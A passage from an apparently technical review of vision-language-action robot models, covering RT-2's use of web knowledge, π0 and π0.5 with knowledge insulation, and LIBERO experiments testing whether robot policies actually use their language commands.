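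MOO, another system in the comparison, used a vision-language model only to find the object. It marks the object with a coloured pixel and passes the image to a policy like RT-1. MOO did better than RT-1 on new objects (58 per cent on the easy ones and 48 on the hard ones), but averaged only 35 per cent across all the new conditions. Marking the object did not make the policy reliable in a new room. RT-2's pretraining seems to have helped with more than finding the object, perhaps because the part of the network that produces movements also had a better representation of the surroundings.

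A footnote discloses a weakness in the comparison. PaLM-E's original pretraining included robot images for high-level planning questions, and some of these images may have resembled the test scenes, though the examples contained no arm movements. The paper gives no such caveat for PaLI-X, which reached the same average, so the possible overlap probably doesn't explain the main result.

### Commands that need knowledge from the web

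These tests show that RT-2 can cope with unfamiliar scenes, but most commands were plain, such as "pick pear". To test whether web knowledge could change what the robot did, Brohan and colleagues wrote 38 commands that depended on ideas absent from the robot data. They gave each command to each model five times.

| Type of command | Example | RT-1 | RT-2 (PaLM-E) | RT-2 (PaLI-X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
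| Symbols (50 trials) | "push coke can on top of heart" | 16 | 36 | 82 |
| Reasoning (110 trials) | "pick a healthy drink" | 16 | 43 | 46 |
| People (30 trials) | "move coke can to taylor swift" | 20 | 43 | 53 |
| Average of the three | | 17 | 40 | 60 |

The larger model's results with symbols are the clearest evidence that RT-2 used meanings learned from the web to control the arm. In one group of tests, the robot had to move a coke can near an X, a 3 or a Y, and the PaLI-X version succeeded in 14 of 15 trials (93 per cent). If all three symbols were on the table each time, a policy that ignored the named symbol and always chose the same one could have succeeded only five times.

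The reasoning score combines several different abilities. The same model scored 58 per cent on colours and commands in other languages, 52 per cent on logos, 48 per cent on nutrition and 25 per cent on mathematics. One of the four mathematics commands, "move banana to 2", requires no calculation. That command was used in five of the 20 mathematics trials, and the model succeeded in five trials in total, so it might have done no arithmetic correctly.

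The PaLM-E version scored 35 per cent on mathematics, and the team attributes its advantage to different pretraining data. That may be right, but the difference is only seven successes against five, which could easily be luck. The gap on symbols, 82 per cent against 36, is much less likely to be.

A robot can also succeed without the relevant knowledge. RT-1 carried out 32 per cent of the nutrition commands, perhaps because there are only a few objects on the table and some of them are healthy. Its 17 per cent average therefore shows roughly how often a robot can succeed through guessing and ordinary robot training.

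The team also describes individual successes that come closer to common sense. Asked to put a strawberry into the correct bowl, the robot put it with similar fruit, although the command didn't explain what made a bowl correct. Asked to pick up the bag that was about to fall off the table, it chose the right one of two bags. But these are selected demonstrations, reported without success rates.

### How much came from pretraining

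RT-2 differs from RT-1 in both size and pretraining, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. The team therefore trained versions of the PaLI-X model in three ways: from random weights on robot data alone, from pretrained weights on robot data alone, and with co-training. The table shows success rates in the new conditions, again with easy and hard tests separated by a slash.

| Size and training | New objects | New backgrounds | New environments | Average |
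|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion, from scratch | 0 / 10 | 46 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 |
| 5 billion, pretrained, then robot data only | 24 / 38 | 79 / 50 | 36 / 23 | 42 |
| 5 billion, pretrained, then co-training | 60 / 38 | 67 / 29 | 44 / 24 | 44 |
| 55 billion, pretrained, then robot data only | 60 / 62 | 75 / 38 | 57 / 19 | 52 |
| 55 billion, pretrained, then co-training | 70 / 62 | 96 / 48 | 63 / 35 | 63 |

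(The last model is the one in the earlier table. Its average is 62.3, which the team rounded to 62 in one place and 63 in the other.)

Size alone did not help. The 5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch averaged 9 per cent, well below the much smaller RT-1, and the team chose not to train a larger one this way. Pretraining raised the average to 42 per cent, which is strong evidence that RT-2's flexibility comes from the pretrained model.

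The case for co-training is weaker, particularly for the smaller model. Co-training added 11 percentage points at 55 billion parameters but only two at 5 billion. In the smaller model, success rose from 24 to 60 per cent on easy new objects but fell from 50 to 29 per cent on hard new backgrounds. Brohan and colleagues conclude that co-training helps at either size because it keeps the model from forgetting what it learned before. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment measured success on robot tasks, not what the model remembered. They also didn't report this comparison for the commands about symbols, logos and celebrities, where forgetting would presumably do the most damage. Later methods, such as knowledge insulation, try to protect pretrained knowledge more directly.

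### Writing a plan before moving

The RT-2 variant that handled the hungry user's command writes a short plan before the action. It is the PaLM-E version, trained for a few hundred more steps on data that includes the plan as an extra line of text. For the command "I'm hungry", the model writes the plan "pick rxbar chocolate" (a snack bar), then the eight numbers. The plan is already in the model's context when it writes the numbers, so the plan can influence them.

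This puts a small version of SayCan inside one network. The plan is phrased like a training instruction, with a familiar verb and a noun, so the action part of the task is much closer to what the model learned from demonstrations. Unlike SayCan's language model, this one also receives images of the kitchen and needs no list of permitted labels. A person can also read the plan, unlike the string of numbers the standard model produces.

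In one example, the model planned to pick up a can of Red Bull for a sleepy user. In another, it chose a rock for a user who wanted something to hammer a nail with. These are sensible readings of vague requests, but a plan can name the right object and still omit part of the request. For "Bring me a drink", the model wrote "pick 7up can". Picking up the can is a necessary step, but the plan doesn't include bringing it to the user.

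The evidence for this variant is entirely qualitative. Brohan and colleagues show examples and report that the model could respond to more sophisticated commands, but they give no success rate and don't compare it with the standard RT-2 on the same commands. The examples also can't show that the plan caused the movement, because the network still has the original command and the image when it writes the numbers. It might have reached for the same can without the plan. One could test this by replacing "pick 7up can" with "pick apple" in the plan and seeing whether the arm changed direction.

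### New meanings but not new motions

Web data helped RT-2 use its physical skills in new ways but didn't teach it new ones. It did poorly at tasks such as folding a towel or wiping with one, using tools, and grasping an object by a particular part, like its handle. It also had trouble with reasoning that involved several indirect steps.

Brohan and colleagues had already reported that RT-1 could only combine concepts it had seen and could not produce a completely new motion. Vision-language pretraining relaxed the first limit but not the second. This 2023 result comes from one set of robot data, so it doesn't show that web data can never help with motion. The researchers also gave no success rates for wiping or folding.

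RT-2's action format can describe wiping as well as reaching, since both are sequences of small shifts and turns. But RT-2 could learn which numbers should follow an image and a command only from the robot data. A web photograph of someone cleaning a table may teach the model what wiping looks like and what it is for, but it doesn't record how the hand moved.

The team blames the narrow range of skills in the demonstrations and suggests videos of people as a possible remedy. Some earlier results with RT-1 also suggest that varied action data matter. When the researchers removed a quarter of RT-1's tasks but kept 97 per cent of its data, its average success rate in unfamiliar conditions fell from 73 to 54 per cent. When they added recordings of a different robot picking objects out of a bin, RT-1's success rate at bin-picking rose from 22 to 39 per cent, even though its own robot had no demonstrations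 of that task.

If someone tells RT-2 to "wipe up the spill", the backbone may well connect the words with a sponge, a wet surface and a dry result. But the policy has only learned movements for verbs such as "pick", "move" and "place", so it might pick up the sponge and set it down next to the puddle.

The model may have taken "wipe" to mean "move the sponge near", which would be an interpretation failure. Or it may have represented the goal correctly but been unable to produce the back-and-forth motion, which would be an execution failure. In SayCan, one could look at the chosen label to help tell which. The standard RT-2 has no such label, and the word "wipe" affects the arm only by changing the probabilities of the next eight numbers. If "wipe with the sponge" and "move the sponge" lead to the same probabilities, the word "wipe" makes no difference to how the arm moves, even if the same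 network could explain the word when asked.

The robot's path sometimes makes it fairly clear whether it misunderstood the command or failed to control the object. Brohan and colleagues also trained a version with 3 billion parameters for a simpler robot that pushes objects around a table. When told to push a red marker to a video game controller, the robot went to the marker, which rolled off the table. When told to push a banana to an apple, it went to the banana but pushed at a point too far from the banana's centre of mass. They treat these as failures to control unfamiliar objects, which is reasonable because the robot went to the right object first.

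The main tables don't show how many failures came from misreading the command and how many from clumsiness. The share of trials in which the robot had the right aim is its success rate divided by its completion rate, which is how often it physically completes a task when it has the right aim. Nobody measured the completion rate. The larger RT-2 succeeded on 60 per cent of the commands that needed web knowledge. If its completion rate on them matched its 91 per cent success rate on familiar tasks, it had the right aim in about 66 per cent of trials (0.60 / 0.91). If its completion rate was closer to the 62 per cent success rate it achieved in unfamiliar conditions, it had the right aim in about 97 per cent (0.60 / 0.62). The second estimate is probably too high, because some failures in unfamiliar conditions must have been failures to recognise the object. Still, the published scores are compatible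 with a model that misunderstood anywhere from very few of the commands to a third of them.

Knowing which object the robot approached first would narrow the range. So would swapped-instruction tests, which researchers later ran on other vision-language-action models.

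## π0.5 and knowledge insulation: what robot training does to the borrowed model

RT-2 output every movement as a string of eight numbers, and its largest version produced only one to three strings per second. That is fast enough to move a can across a table, but folding a shirt takes quick, smooth movements of two arms at once. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company whose researchers include several people who worked on SayCan, sped this up by attaching a second network to the VLM to produce the movements.

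The new design was more dexterous but sometimes ignored commands. In an example from Physical Intelligence's *VLAs that Train Fast, Run Fast, and Generalize Better* (2025), someone tells a robot to put a spoon in the container for dishes, and it picks up a piece of rubbish instead. A VLM can usually find a spoon in a photograph, so the researchers suspected that training the new network had damaged the VLM.

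### A separate network for movement

*π0* (2024) introduced the design, in which a VLM backbone receives the camera images and the command, and a smaller network, the action expert, uses the backbone's internal activations to compute a "chunk" of upcoming movements. The backbone is PaliGemma, a Google model with about 3 billion parameters, and the action expert has about 300 million. In π0.5, the 2025 successor, a chunk contains 50 actions, or one second of movement.

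The action expert uses flow matching, a method that turns random noise into a plausible movement. During training, a program mixes a recorded chunk a with noise ω in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

a_τ = τa + (1 − τ)ω

The expert learns to predict the difference ω − a from this mixture, the images and the command. To move the arm, it starts from pure noise and subtracts a tenth of its predicted difference in each of ten steps. If the right movement is 2 cm and the noise is −1 cm, the difference is −3 cm, so each step adds 0.3 cm and ten steps lead from −1 cm to 2 cm. In practice, the expert makes a new estimate of the difference at each step.

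Different noise can lead to different movements, which is useful when there are several good ones. If half the demonstrators passed a glass on the left and half on the right, the average of their movements would hit the glass, but flow matching can produce a movement that passes on one side. Flow matching is also fast. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that π0 can update its movements 10 times per second, compared with about 1.3 times for models that write actions as tokens.

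### How an untrained network can harm a trained one

The backbone starts with what it learned from the web, but the action expert starts with random weights. Training adjusts both to reduce the error in the predicted movement. It works backwards from the error to calculate the direction in which to change each weight. These directions make up the gradient, which in π0 passes through the action expert into the backbone.

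A toy example shows the problem. Suppose the backbone passes on a single number h, the expert multiplies it by a weight w, and the right movement is a. The error is (wh − a)², and training changes h in proportion to

−2w(wh − a)

Let h and a both be 1. Training pushes h up by 0.5 if w starts at 0.5, and down by 1.5 if w starts at −0.5. The expert's weight will soon improve, but by then the backbone has changed to suit an arbitrary starting value. In a real model, h would be one of thousands of numbers that together represent the spoon, the table and the command.

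Driess and colleagues attribute π0's poor command-following to this interference and say their experiments strongly support that explanation. Physical Intelligence suggests that the gradients disrupt the model's language processing, so it comes to rely on other patterns in the data. In recordings of people clearing a table, for example, almost everything gets cleared eventually, so a policy can do fairly well by grasping whatever looks easiest to reach and ignoring the instruction.

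### Blocking the gradient

Knowledge insulation, the remedy that Driess and colleagues propose, leaves the action expert free to use the backbone's activations but prevents its errors from changing the backbone. Training then works as follows:

1. The backbone processes the images and the command, and the action expert uses the result to predict a chunk of movement.
2. The gradient from the expert's error adjusts the expert's weights and stops there.
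3. The backbone separately predicts the same chunk as a sequence of tokens, and the error in those tokens adjusts the backbone.
4. The backbone also trains on image captions, questions about pictures, the locations of objects and descriptions of what a robot should do next.

When the robot is running, it ignores the action tokens and moves as the expert directs.

The block is a small change to the attention layers, where the expert takes in information from the backbone as "keys" and "values". The program still uses these keys and values but treats them as constants when it computes the expert's gradient. In the toy example, h would still reach the expert, but the expert's error would not change h. The program also prevents the two predictions from using each other, since otherwise the expert could copy the answer from the tokens.

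Step 3 is essential because a backbone trained only on web data was never trained to represent what an arm needs, such as the exact angle of a drawer handle. It learns to represent such details by predicting the tokens. This training doesn't involve the expert's random weights, and the task resembles the word prediction that the backbone was already trained on.

With plain bins like RT-2's, one second of movement for π0.5's robots (50 actions of 18 numbers each) would take 900 tokens, so the researchers instead use FAST, which describes each joint's motion as a sum of waves, rounds the result and gives each common pattern a single token. Plain bins also helped in their tests, but less than FAST did.

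A simpler way to protect the backbone would be to freeze it and train only the expert, but this scored 0 per cent on shirt-folding. Frozen models can be enough for easier movements. In *Can Pretrained Vision-Language Embeddings Alone Guide Robot Navigation?*, Subedi, Haroon and colleagues (2025) trained a small policy on the output of a frozen image-and-text model to drive a simulated robot to one of five coloured balls. The robot reached the right ball in 74 of 100 trials, although it took about three times as many steps as a controller that was given the position of everything in the scene. The policy had to control only two wheels, and its command included whether the ball was to the left, to the right or straight ahead, whereas folding a shirt requires much more detail about the scene.

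### What the block changed

Driess and colleagues compared how well several models cleared a table. The robot had to put 12 objects into a container for dishes or one for rubbish, following spoken-style commands about which to take, and earned a point for each object in the right place. The table summarises the results for models trained on one type of robot. OpenVLA-OFT, their adaptation of another VLA, predicts all the actions in a chunk at once.

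| Model | What adjusts the backbone | Follows commands | Clears the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | The action expert's errors | Poorly | Less well |
| π0-FAST | Errors in action tokens | Well | Well, but takes twice as long |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Errors in actions predicted all at once | Well | Worst |
| Both kinds of training, no block | The expert's errors and token errors | Well | Well |
| Knowledge insulation | Token errors only | Well | Best |

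OpenVLA-OFT went for the right objects but often didn't manage the task, so its failures were mostly execution failures. π0 had the opposite weakness.

The block made more difference when a one-armed robot had to open a kitchen drawer, put three objects in and close it, in a room absent from the training data. Insulation gave the best result. The version without the block had trouble following commands, as did π0, while π0-FAST moved slowly and often couldn't open the drawer. But each model had only ten attempts. If the blocked and unblocked versions were equally good, the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed would be 4.9 per cent for the drawer and 8.3 per cent for folding shirts. The drawer result therefore barely meets the usual 5 per cent standard, and the shirt result doesn't meet it.

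Web data can partly replace the block. When the researchers trained a model on data from many kinds of robots, removing the web data harmed command-following most in the version without the block. That version followed commands well when web data was included. In a test with unfamiliar objects, web data helped more than anything else, and the block mattered most when there was no web data.

The gains over π0 are much clearer than the contribution of the block alone. π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach a similar performance, which far outweighs the 20 per cent of extra computation that insulation adds to training. The gap was smaller on DROID, a set of tabletop tasks with public data: the insulated model scored 0.55, π0 0.49 and π0-FAST 0.45, all ±0.09. Driess and colleagues also say that their model's command-following is "still far from perfect", probably because of the same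 kind of pattern in the data that lets a policy clear a table without using the instructions.

### π0.5 in unfamiliar homes

π0.5 came out in April 2025, a month before the insulation paper, and protects its backbone mainly through the order of training. The backbone first learns from action tokens for 280,000 steps with no action expert attached. The engineers then add the expert and train both together for another 80,000 steps, with web data still in the mixture.

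In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) set out to train a two-armed robot on wheels to tidy homes it had never seen. They had about 400 hours of recordings of such robots in about 100 homes, but these provided only 2.4 per cent of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from fixed robot arms in other homes, laboratory robots, the web and labels that break a task into steps. In the second stage, they added examples in which a person chose each step of a task and told the robot to do it, while the policy controlled the robot's movements.

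The model plans before it moves. Given a command ℓ and an observation o, it first writes a short subtask ℓ′ and then produces the actions a:

π(a, ℓ′ | o, ℓ) = π(ℓ′ | o, ℓ) × π(a | o, ℓ′)

The last factor contains the subtask ℓ′ but not the original command ℓ, so the command can affect the movement only through the subtask. Although a single model does both steps, any detail that the subtask omits doesn't reach the part that moves the arm. By contrast, the RT-2 variant that wrote plans still had the user's words when it chose the movement. Black and colleagues acknowledge that π0.5 handles only fairly simple requests and suggest training it on more complex ones.

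The π0.5 paper describes tests in three real homes, with ten trials for each task. The robot had been trained on these kinds of task, but not in these homes or with the objects in them. The paper reports that the robot consistently succeeded at putting dishes in the sink, objects in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. Many of these tasks took two to five minutes, and demonstrations of cleaning a whole room lasted 10 to 15.

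The scores measure progress through a task. In the dishes task, the robot gets one point for each of four items it picks up and another for each one it puts in the sink. Damaging a dish doesn't lower the score. Black and colleagues report that the robot sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away, because its planning easily strayed from the task.

The π0.5 paper tests how much variety the robot needed by comparing versions trained on the same amount of mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Performance generally rose with the number of locations. In mock homes, the version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained in those homes. Both versions needed the other data sources, and a version trained in the mock homes without them did significantly worse.

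### Which data mattered

To test language more strictly, Black and colleagues put five objects on a kitchen counter and told the robot to put one of them in a drawer or sink. The requested object was always farther away than the others. A policy that couldn't interpret the command would choose correctly about 20 per cent of the time, they estimate, and one that always took the nearest object would do even worse. They scored choosing the right object separately from putting it in the right place. In one version, the objects were a funnel, a pill bottle, a grill lighter, an ordinary lighter and safety goggles, none of which appeared in the training data.

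Removing the web data made the robot significantly worse with these unfamiliar objects. It made no significant difference to the household tasks as a whole, although results for the drawer task fell substantially. This makes sense, since the robot has to recognize the many different things that can go in a kitchen drawer. Dishes are a narrower category, and the robot data already include plenty of them. Removing the data from either fixed arms or laboratory robots made the robot worse at both the household tasks and choosing objects. Removing both sources hurt the household tasks even more.

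Web data therefore seem to help most with deciding what a word refers to, while data from other robots help with both that and handling the object. RT-2's test of co-training gave similar but less clear evidence. But π0.5 was only slightly better at following commands than a comparison model trained without web data or subtask labels, and both were far better than the original π0. Like π0.5, the comparison model had learned from action tokens, so how the backbone learned to move seems to have mattered more than the extra data, at least in this test.

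The researchers also varied the part that writes the subtasks while keeping the part that moves the robot the same. The full model did best, even compared with a human expert choosing the subtasks. The second-best version was trained on subtask labels but wrote no subtasks when it ran. Much of the benefit therefore came from learning to break tasks down. Performance dropped significantly when training left out the examples in which people talked the robot through a task, although these were only about 11 per cent of the planning examples for mobile robots.

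GPT-4 did worst as the planner. The team gave it a description of the task and a list of common subtask labels to choose from, much as SayCan does. Its training surely covered the fact that dirty plates go in the sink, but not what this robot could do or which subtasks would lead to a good result, so common sense about kitchens was less useful here than experience with the robot.

Removing web data from the planner made the household results significantly worse, which seems inconsistent with the earlier finding that removing it from the whole model did not. With ten trials per task, a real effect could easily be statistically significant in one experiment but not in the other.

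### Erased or unused

Driess and colleagues conclude that ordinary training causes a "significant loss of pre-trained knowledge". Their evidence is that the robot chooses the wrong objects. Training may have erased the backbone's knowledge of objects such as spoons, or the knowledge may remain but have little effect on the arm because the action expert learned to rely on something else.

One could separate the two by showing the backbone a picture of the table before and after robot training and asking it to find the spoon. Combined with the robot's own choice, its answer would suggest the following:

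| After robot training | The robot goes for the spoon | The robot goes for the rubbish |
|---|---|---|
| The backbone can find the spoon | The knowledge remains and probably guides the arm | The knowledge remains but is unused |
| The backbone cannot find the spoon | The robot learned about spoons from robot data | The knowledge is probably erased |

The lower row needs to be interpreted carefully. After thousands of steps spent predicting actions, a model might fail to answer simply because it no longer tends to reply in words. If a few example questions and answers restored its ability to answer, the knowledge was probably never lost.

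Driess and colleagues didn't report such a test, so their results are only indirect evidence. Web data helped most where the gradients could damage the model's existing knowledge. This is consistent with erasure, since practising with captions and questions should preserve that knowledge. But locating objects in pictures might also teach the model to connect words with places in a scene, which would help even if it had forgotten nothing.

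The frozen backbone is the clearest case of knowledge that remains but doesn't produce the right action. Its weights hadn't changed, so it retained everything it had learned from the web, but the robot couldn't fold a shirt. The insulated model's lapses may also reflect knowledge it has but doesn't use, if the paper is right that patterns in the training data sometimes lead it to ignore instructions.

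If robot training has erased the knowledge, an engineer needs a gentler way of training, such as the block, or more web data. If the knowledge is present but unused, the engineer needs to change the robot data so that the same scene appears with different commands and different correct actions. A policy that ignores the words will then make errors during training, and training on those errors pushes it to use the words.

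Experiments by Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, help to show that we can't tell from ordinary success rates which of the two has happened. They trained robot policies for LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks. A policy with a pretrained video model as its backbone succeeded in about 97 per cent of trials. When they replaced the pretrained weights with random ones, success fell to between 71 and 84 per cent, depending on the training target. A policy can therefore score fairly high even if its backbone has learned nothing from the web.

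On LIBERO-Plus, which varies the same tasks, a policy with a vision-language backbone succeeded in 81 per cent of trials. A policy whose backbone had learned only from images, with a separate network to process the command, reached 70 per cent. Yu and colleagues warn that the designs differ in other ways, so the 11-point gap doesn't measure the value of language pretraining.

### Training on the robot's own experience

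The next models in the line add reinforcement learning, which raises the question again. *π\*0.6* (2025) describes a model that starts from π0.6, an improved version of π0.5, and learns from its own attempts as well as from demonstrations and human corrections. A value function estimates how well the task is going, and a program labels each action according to whether it led to a better result than expected. The policy receives this label as an extra input, so it can learn from both good and bad attempts without confusing them. When the robot is at work, the engineers set the label to "better".

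Physical Intelligence says this training aims to raise the success rate and get more work done in a given time. Both could improve without any change in how well the model follows commands. If a robot spends all day folding laundry, a policy that only recognises laundry earns as much reward as one that uses the instruction. Such practice might even weaken the instruction's influence on what the robot does. If the robot instead practises several commands in the same scene, and the reward depends on which one it received, a policy that ignores the words earns less, so reinforcement learning should make them matter more.

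π0.5's test with five objects, repeated before and after this training, would show which way the influence had moved. The same test would suit the 2026 model that Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, call "steerable", since a steerable robot should change what it does when only the command changes.

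## LIBERO with changed instructions: whether the policy uses the words

Swapped-instruction tests are slow on a real robot because someone has to put every object back after each attempt, while a simulator can reset the scene instantly and run thousands of attempts. Much of the evidence on whether vision-language-action models use their commands therefore comes from LIBERO, a 2023 set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles groceries, bowls and a stove.

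LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks each. In LIBERO-Object, every task is to put one grocery item in a basket, and each item has its own arrangement of other groceries. In LIBERO-Spatial, every task is to put a black bowl on a plate, and only the starting positions differ. LIBERO-Goal has a single scene with ten goals, such as turning on the stove or putting the wine bottle on top of the cabinet. The tasks in LIBERO-Long have several steps. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, point out that the command is the only clue to the task in Goal, while in Object and Spatial the layout is also a clue.

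Many models score above 95 per cent on LIBERO. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) objects that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except that the objects start in very slightly different places. A policy could do well by repeating the movement it learned for each scene, without using the command.

### When the scene already gives the task

When every recording with a milk carton in view ends at the fridge, the command adds nothing to what the picture already shows. Information theory makes this exact. Let O be the observation, L the command and A the demonstrator's action. H(A | O) is the average uncertainty about the action for someone who sees only the picture, and H(A | O, L) is what remains for someone who also reads the command. The difference is the mutual information between action and command, given the observation:

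I(A; L | O) = H(A | O) − H(A | O, L)

Behaviour cloning minimises the average of −log π(a | o, ℓ), where a is the action, o the observation and ℓ the command. The lowest average a policy can reach is H(A | O, L) if it uses the command and H(A | O) if it ignores it. The difference is I(A; L | O), the mutual information between action and command given the observation. If each scene has only one command, the command is a function of the observation, ℓ = f(o), and adds no information to it. Then p(a | o, ℓ) = p(a | o), the mutual information is zero, and a policy that ignores the command can reach the lowest possible loss.

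The consequences for a test score are easy to work out. Take a policy that ignores words but has learned to carry out every task perfectly. If the test has ten scenes with one task each, it scores 100 per cent. If the test has one scene with ten equally frequent tasks, the policy sees the same picture each time. Say that it carries out task j with probability qⱼ. Its success rate is then

(1/10) × q₁ + (1/10) × q₂ + … + (1/10) × q₁₀ = 1/10

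because the probabilities add up to 1. It scores 10 per cent whether it always turns on the stove or picks a task at random.

LIBERO-Object is close to the first case and LIBERO-Goal is the second. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran three models on LIBERO with and without the command. The table gives the success rates in per cent, in that order.

| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 |
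|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 98.4 / 98.2 | 98.8 / 26.8 | 98.2 / 56.6 |
| Spatial | 97.6 / 83.2 | 96.8 / 28.0 | 98.8 / 68.2 |
| Goal | 97.9 / 10.0 | 95.8 / 3.4 | 98.0 / 10.2 |
| Long | 94.5 / 85.0 | 85.2 / 15.6 | 92.4 / 71.6 |

OpenVLA-OFT scores very close to the predicted 100 and 10 per cent. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) also removed the command in *LIBERO-Plus* and report that OpenVLA-OFT's score fell significantly only on Long. That is hard to reconcile with the 10 per cent on Goal, but Xie and Alanwar also found about 10 per cent on Goal, and a policy that doesn't know which of ten tasks to do can't do better.

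π0 did much worse without commands, even on Object. One might conclude that it had been using them, but an empty command is also an unfamiliar input, and it could upset a policy that had no real need of the words. Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, provide evidence for the second explanation. They replaced every command with a phrase such as "do something". The ordinary π0 succeeded in 43.4 per cent of trials on Object and 2.2 per cent on Goal. A "steered" version, which they had modified to strengthen the effect of language, succeeded in 96.2 per cent on Object and 5.4 per cent on Goal. The picture was therefore enough for a π0 model to do nearly all the Object tasks, and almost useless for choosing among the Goal tasks.

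With the command "do something", average success over the four suites rose from 26 to 62.5 per cent with steering. This is odd, because Zhan and colleagues warn that steering may make a robot hesitate when a command is this vague. Steering enlarges the difference between what the model would do with the command and without it, and "do something" should make very little difference. The improvement may be a side effect of how they trained the steered model.

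### Asking for a different object

Removing a command shows only whether a policy needs one. Three groups have built versions of LIBERO that test what a policy does when the command conflicts with the scene's usual task.

LIBERO-Plus changes seven aspects of the tasks, including the camera angle, the lighting and the wording of commands. Rewording the commands lowered success by an average of 25.3 percentage points, the second-smallest drop of the seven, and OpenVLA-OFT fell only from 97.1 to 81.5 per cent. To test whether the models were simply good at language, Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, and changed the definition of success to match. Success fell almost to zero. When told to pick up the butter, the robot picked up the alphabet soup it had learned to fetch in that scene, and when told in another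 command to pick up the tomato sauce, it picked up the butter.

These are clear interpretation failures, because the arm competently fetched the wrong object. As with SayCan's errors, an agent that took the instruction literally would have done better. But Fei and colleagues overstate this when they say that models "tend to ignore language instructions completely". They ran this test on the Object suite, where the models could learn the training tasks without using the words, and a model that ignored language everywhere could not score 98 per cent on the Goal suite.

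LIBERO-PRO varies the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording, the task and the surroundings. Under some of these changes, models that had scored over 90 per cent scored 0.0 per cent. A model trained to put salad dressing in the basket still did so when the command was "xxx". When the researchers replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the model grasped the soup, and when they took the dressing away, it closed its gripper on empty air.

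Only some of these results are about language. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual position, and π0.5 failed beyond about 0.4. A robot that reaches for the place where the bottle used to be will fail even if it understands the command. The 0.0 result is therefore good evidence that the models had memorised positions, but much weaker evidence about whether they had used the words. In a more relevant test by the same team, a model could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but consistently failed when one command asked for both.

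LIBERO-CF, by Fang and colleagues, separates the two kinds of failure better. It has 50 tasks that are possible in LIBERO's scenes but rare or absent in the training data for those scenes. Some involve an object that had only been part of the background, and others involve an object that was absent from fine-tuning. The researchers recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object and whether the robot finished the task. They recorded the same for the task the robot had originally learned in that scene. The table gives averages in per cent.

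| Model | Touches requested object | Completes requested task | Touches usual object | Completes usual task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 83.6 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 65.6 | 60.9 |

All three models usually did what they had learned to do in the scene. Poor execution also accounts for part of the low success rates. In the tasks based on Spatial, π0 touched the requested object in 70.9 per cent of trials but completed the task in only 34.4 per cent. It was trained on few or no demonstrations of that movement in that scene, so some failures of execution are to be expected.

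Fang and colleagues then removed the usual object and repeated the Spatial-based commands. Average success rose from 20 to 40 per cent, and π0.5's rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent. The robot could already do many of these tasks, but went for the familiar object when it was there. Part of the rise in touching the correct object (from 39.0 to 64.4 per cent) may be due to chance, since there were fewer objects to touch.

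### The same policy, with and without a reason to use words

Xie and Alanwar compared the suites directly in 21,350 simulated episodes of OpenVLA-OFT. They kept the starting scene, replaced the command with one for another task that was possible in that scene, and checked which of the suite's goals the robot reached.

On Goal, the robot completed the newly commanded task in 97 per cent of episodes. On Object, it did so in 0 to 1 per cent, and completed the scene's usual task in 97 to 100 per cent. These results came from separate policies, each trained on one suite, so the researchers repeated the test with a single policy trained on all four. It followed 98 per cent of the swapped commands on Goal and none on Object. The single policy therefore used language in the Goal scene but not in the Object scenes, depending on whether its training in each scene had required it.

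The researchers also degraded the commands in stages. On Goal, the first policy did the right task in 74 per cent of episodes when it received only the main content words, and in 67 per cent when some words were missing at random. With gibberish or no command, it defaulted to one task, either turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it, and was right in 10 to 13 per cent of episodes. On Object, replacing the command with gibberish made no difference.

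π0.5, which they tested in another 5,400 episodes, behaved similarly on Goal but differently on Object. There it did the requested task in 28 per cent of swapped episodes, the usual task in 30 per cent and neither in 42 per cent. The command clearly had some effect, but often only enough to disrupt the usual behaviour. Fine-tuning had given π0.5 no more reason to use words on Object than OpenVLA-OFT had, so the difference must come from something else in how the two models were built or trained.

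This is consistent with the mathematics, because a policy can reach the lowest loss with either the scene or the command when both identify the task. The loss doesn't determine which one it will learn to use. Xie and Alanwar showed with a further experiment on Goal that redundancy isn't enough to make a policy ignore the command. They painted a coloured square in the corner of every training image, with a different colour for each of the ten tasks, which made the command redundant there too. When the square and the command disagreed, the policy followed the command in 92 per cent of episodes, against 93 per cent for a policy trained without squares. With an unreadable command, it did the task that matched the square in only 7 to 8 per cent.

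Xie and Alanwar think the model had already learned to process language in its earlier training, so it used the words to fit the data before it had learned anything about the square. In Object, the model's image network already represents the layout well, so the model learns to use the layout first. This explanation is plausible, though a small square may also be harder to notice than a whole table of groceries. The experiment at least shows that when each scene has only one command, a policy can ignore language but doesn't have to.

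### Familiar labels or meanings

To score 97 per cent on Goal, the policy only had to tell ten known sentences apart, because all ten commands had appeared in training with that exact scene. It could have treated each sentence as an arbitrary label for a task. Rewording the commands tests whether it learned more than that.

Zhan and colleagues reworded the Goal commands in several ways. The table uses the command "Put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet" as its example and gives percentage success rates for the whole suite.

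| Change | Example | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 95.8 | 97.2 |
| Words in random order | | 91.6 | 94.8 |
| Simple paraphrase | "Move the wine bottle onto the cabinet top" | 91.4 | 95.0 |
| Irrelevant addition | "Once you've got a steady hold" comes first | 55.8 | 93.2 |
| Steps and end state | Move the bottle over the cabinet and let go once it is stable | 28.4 | 90.6 |
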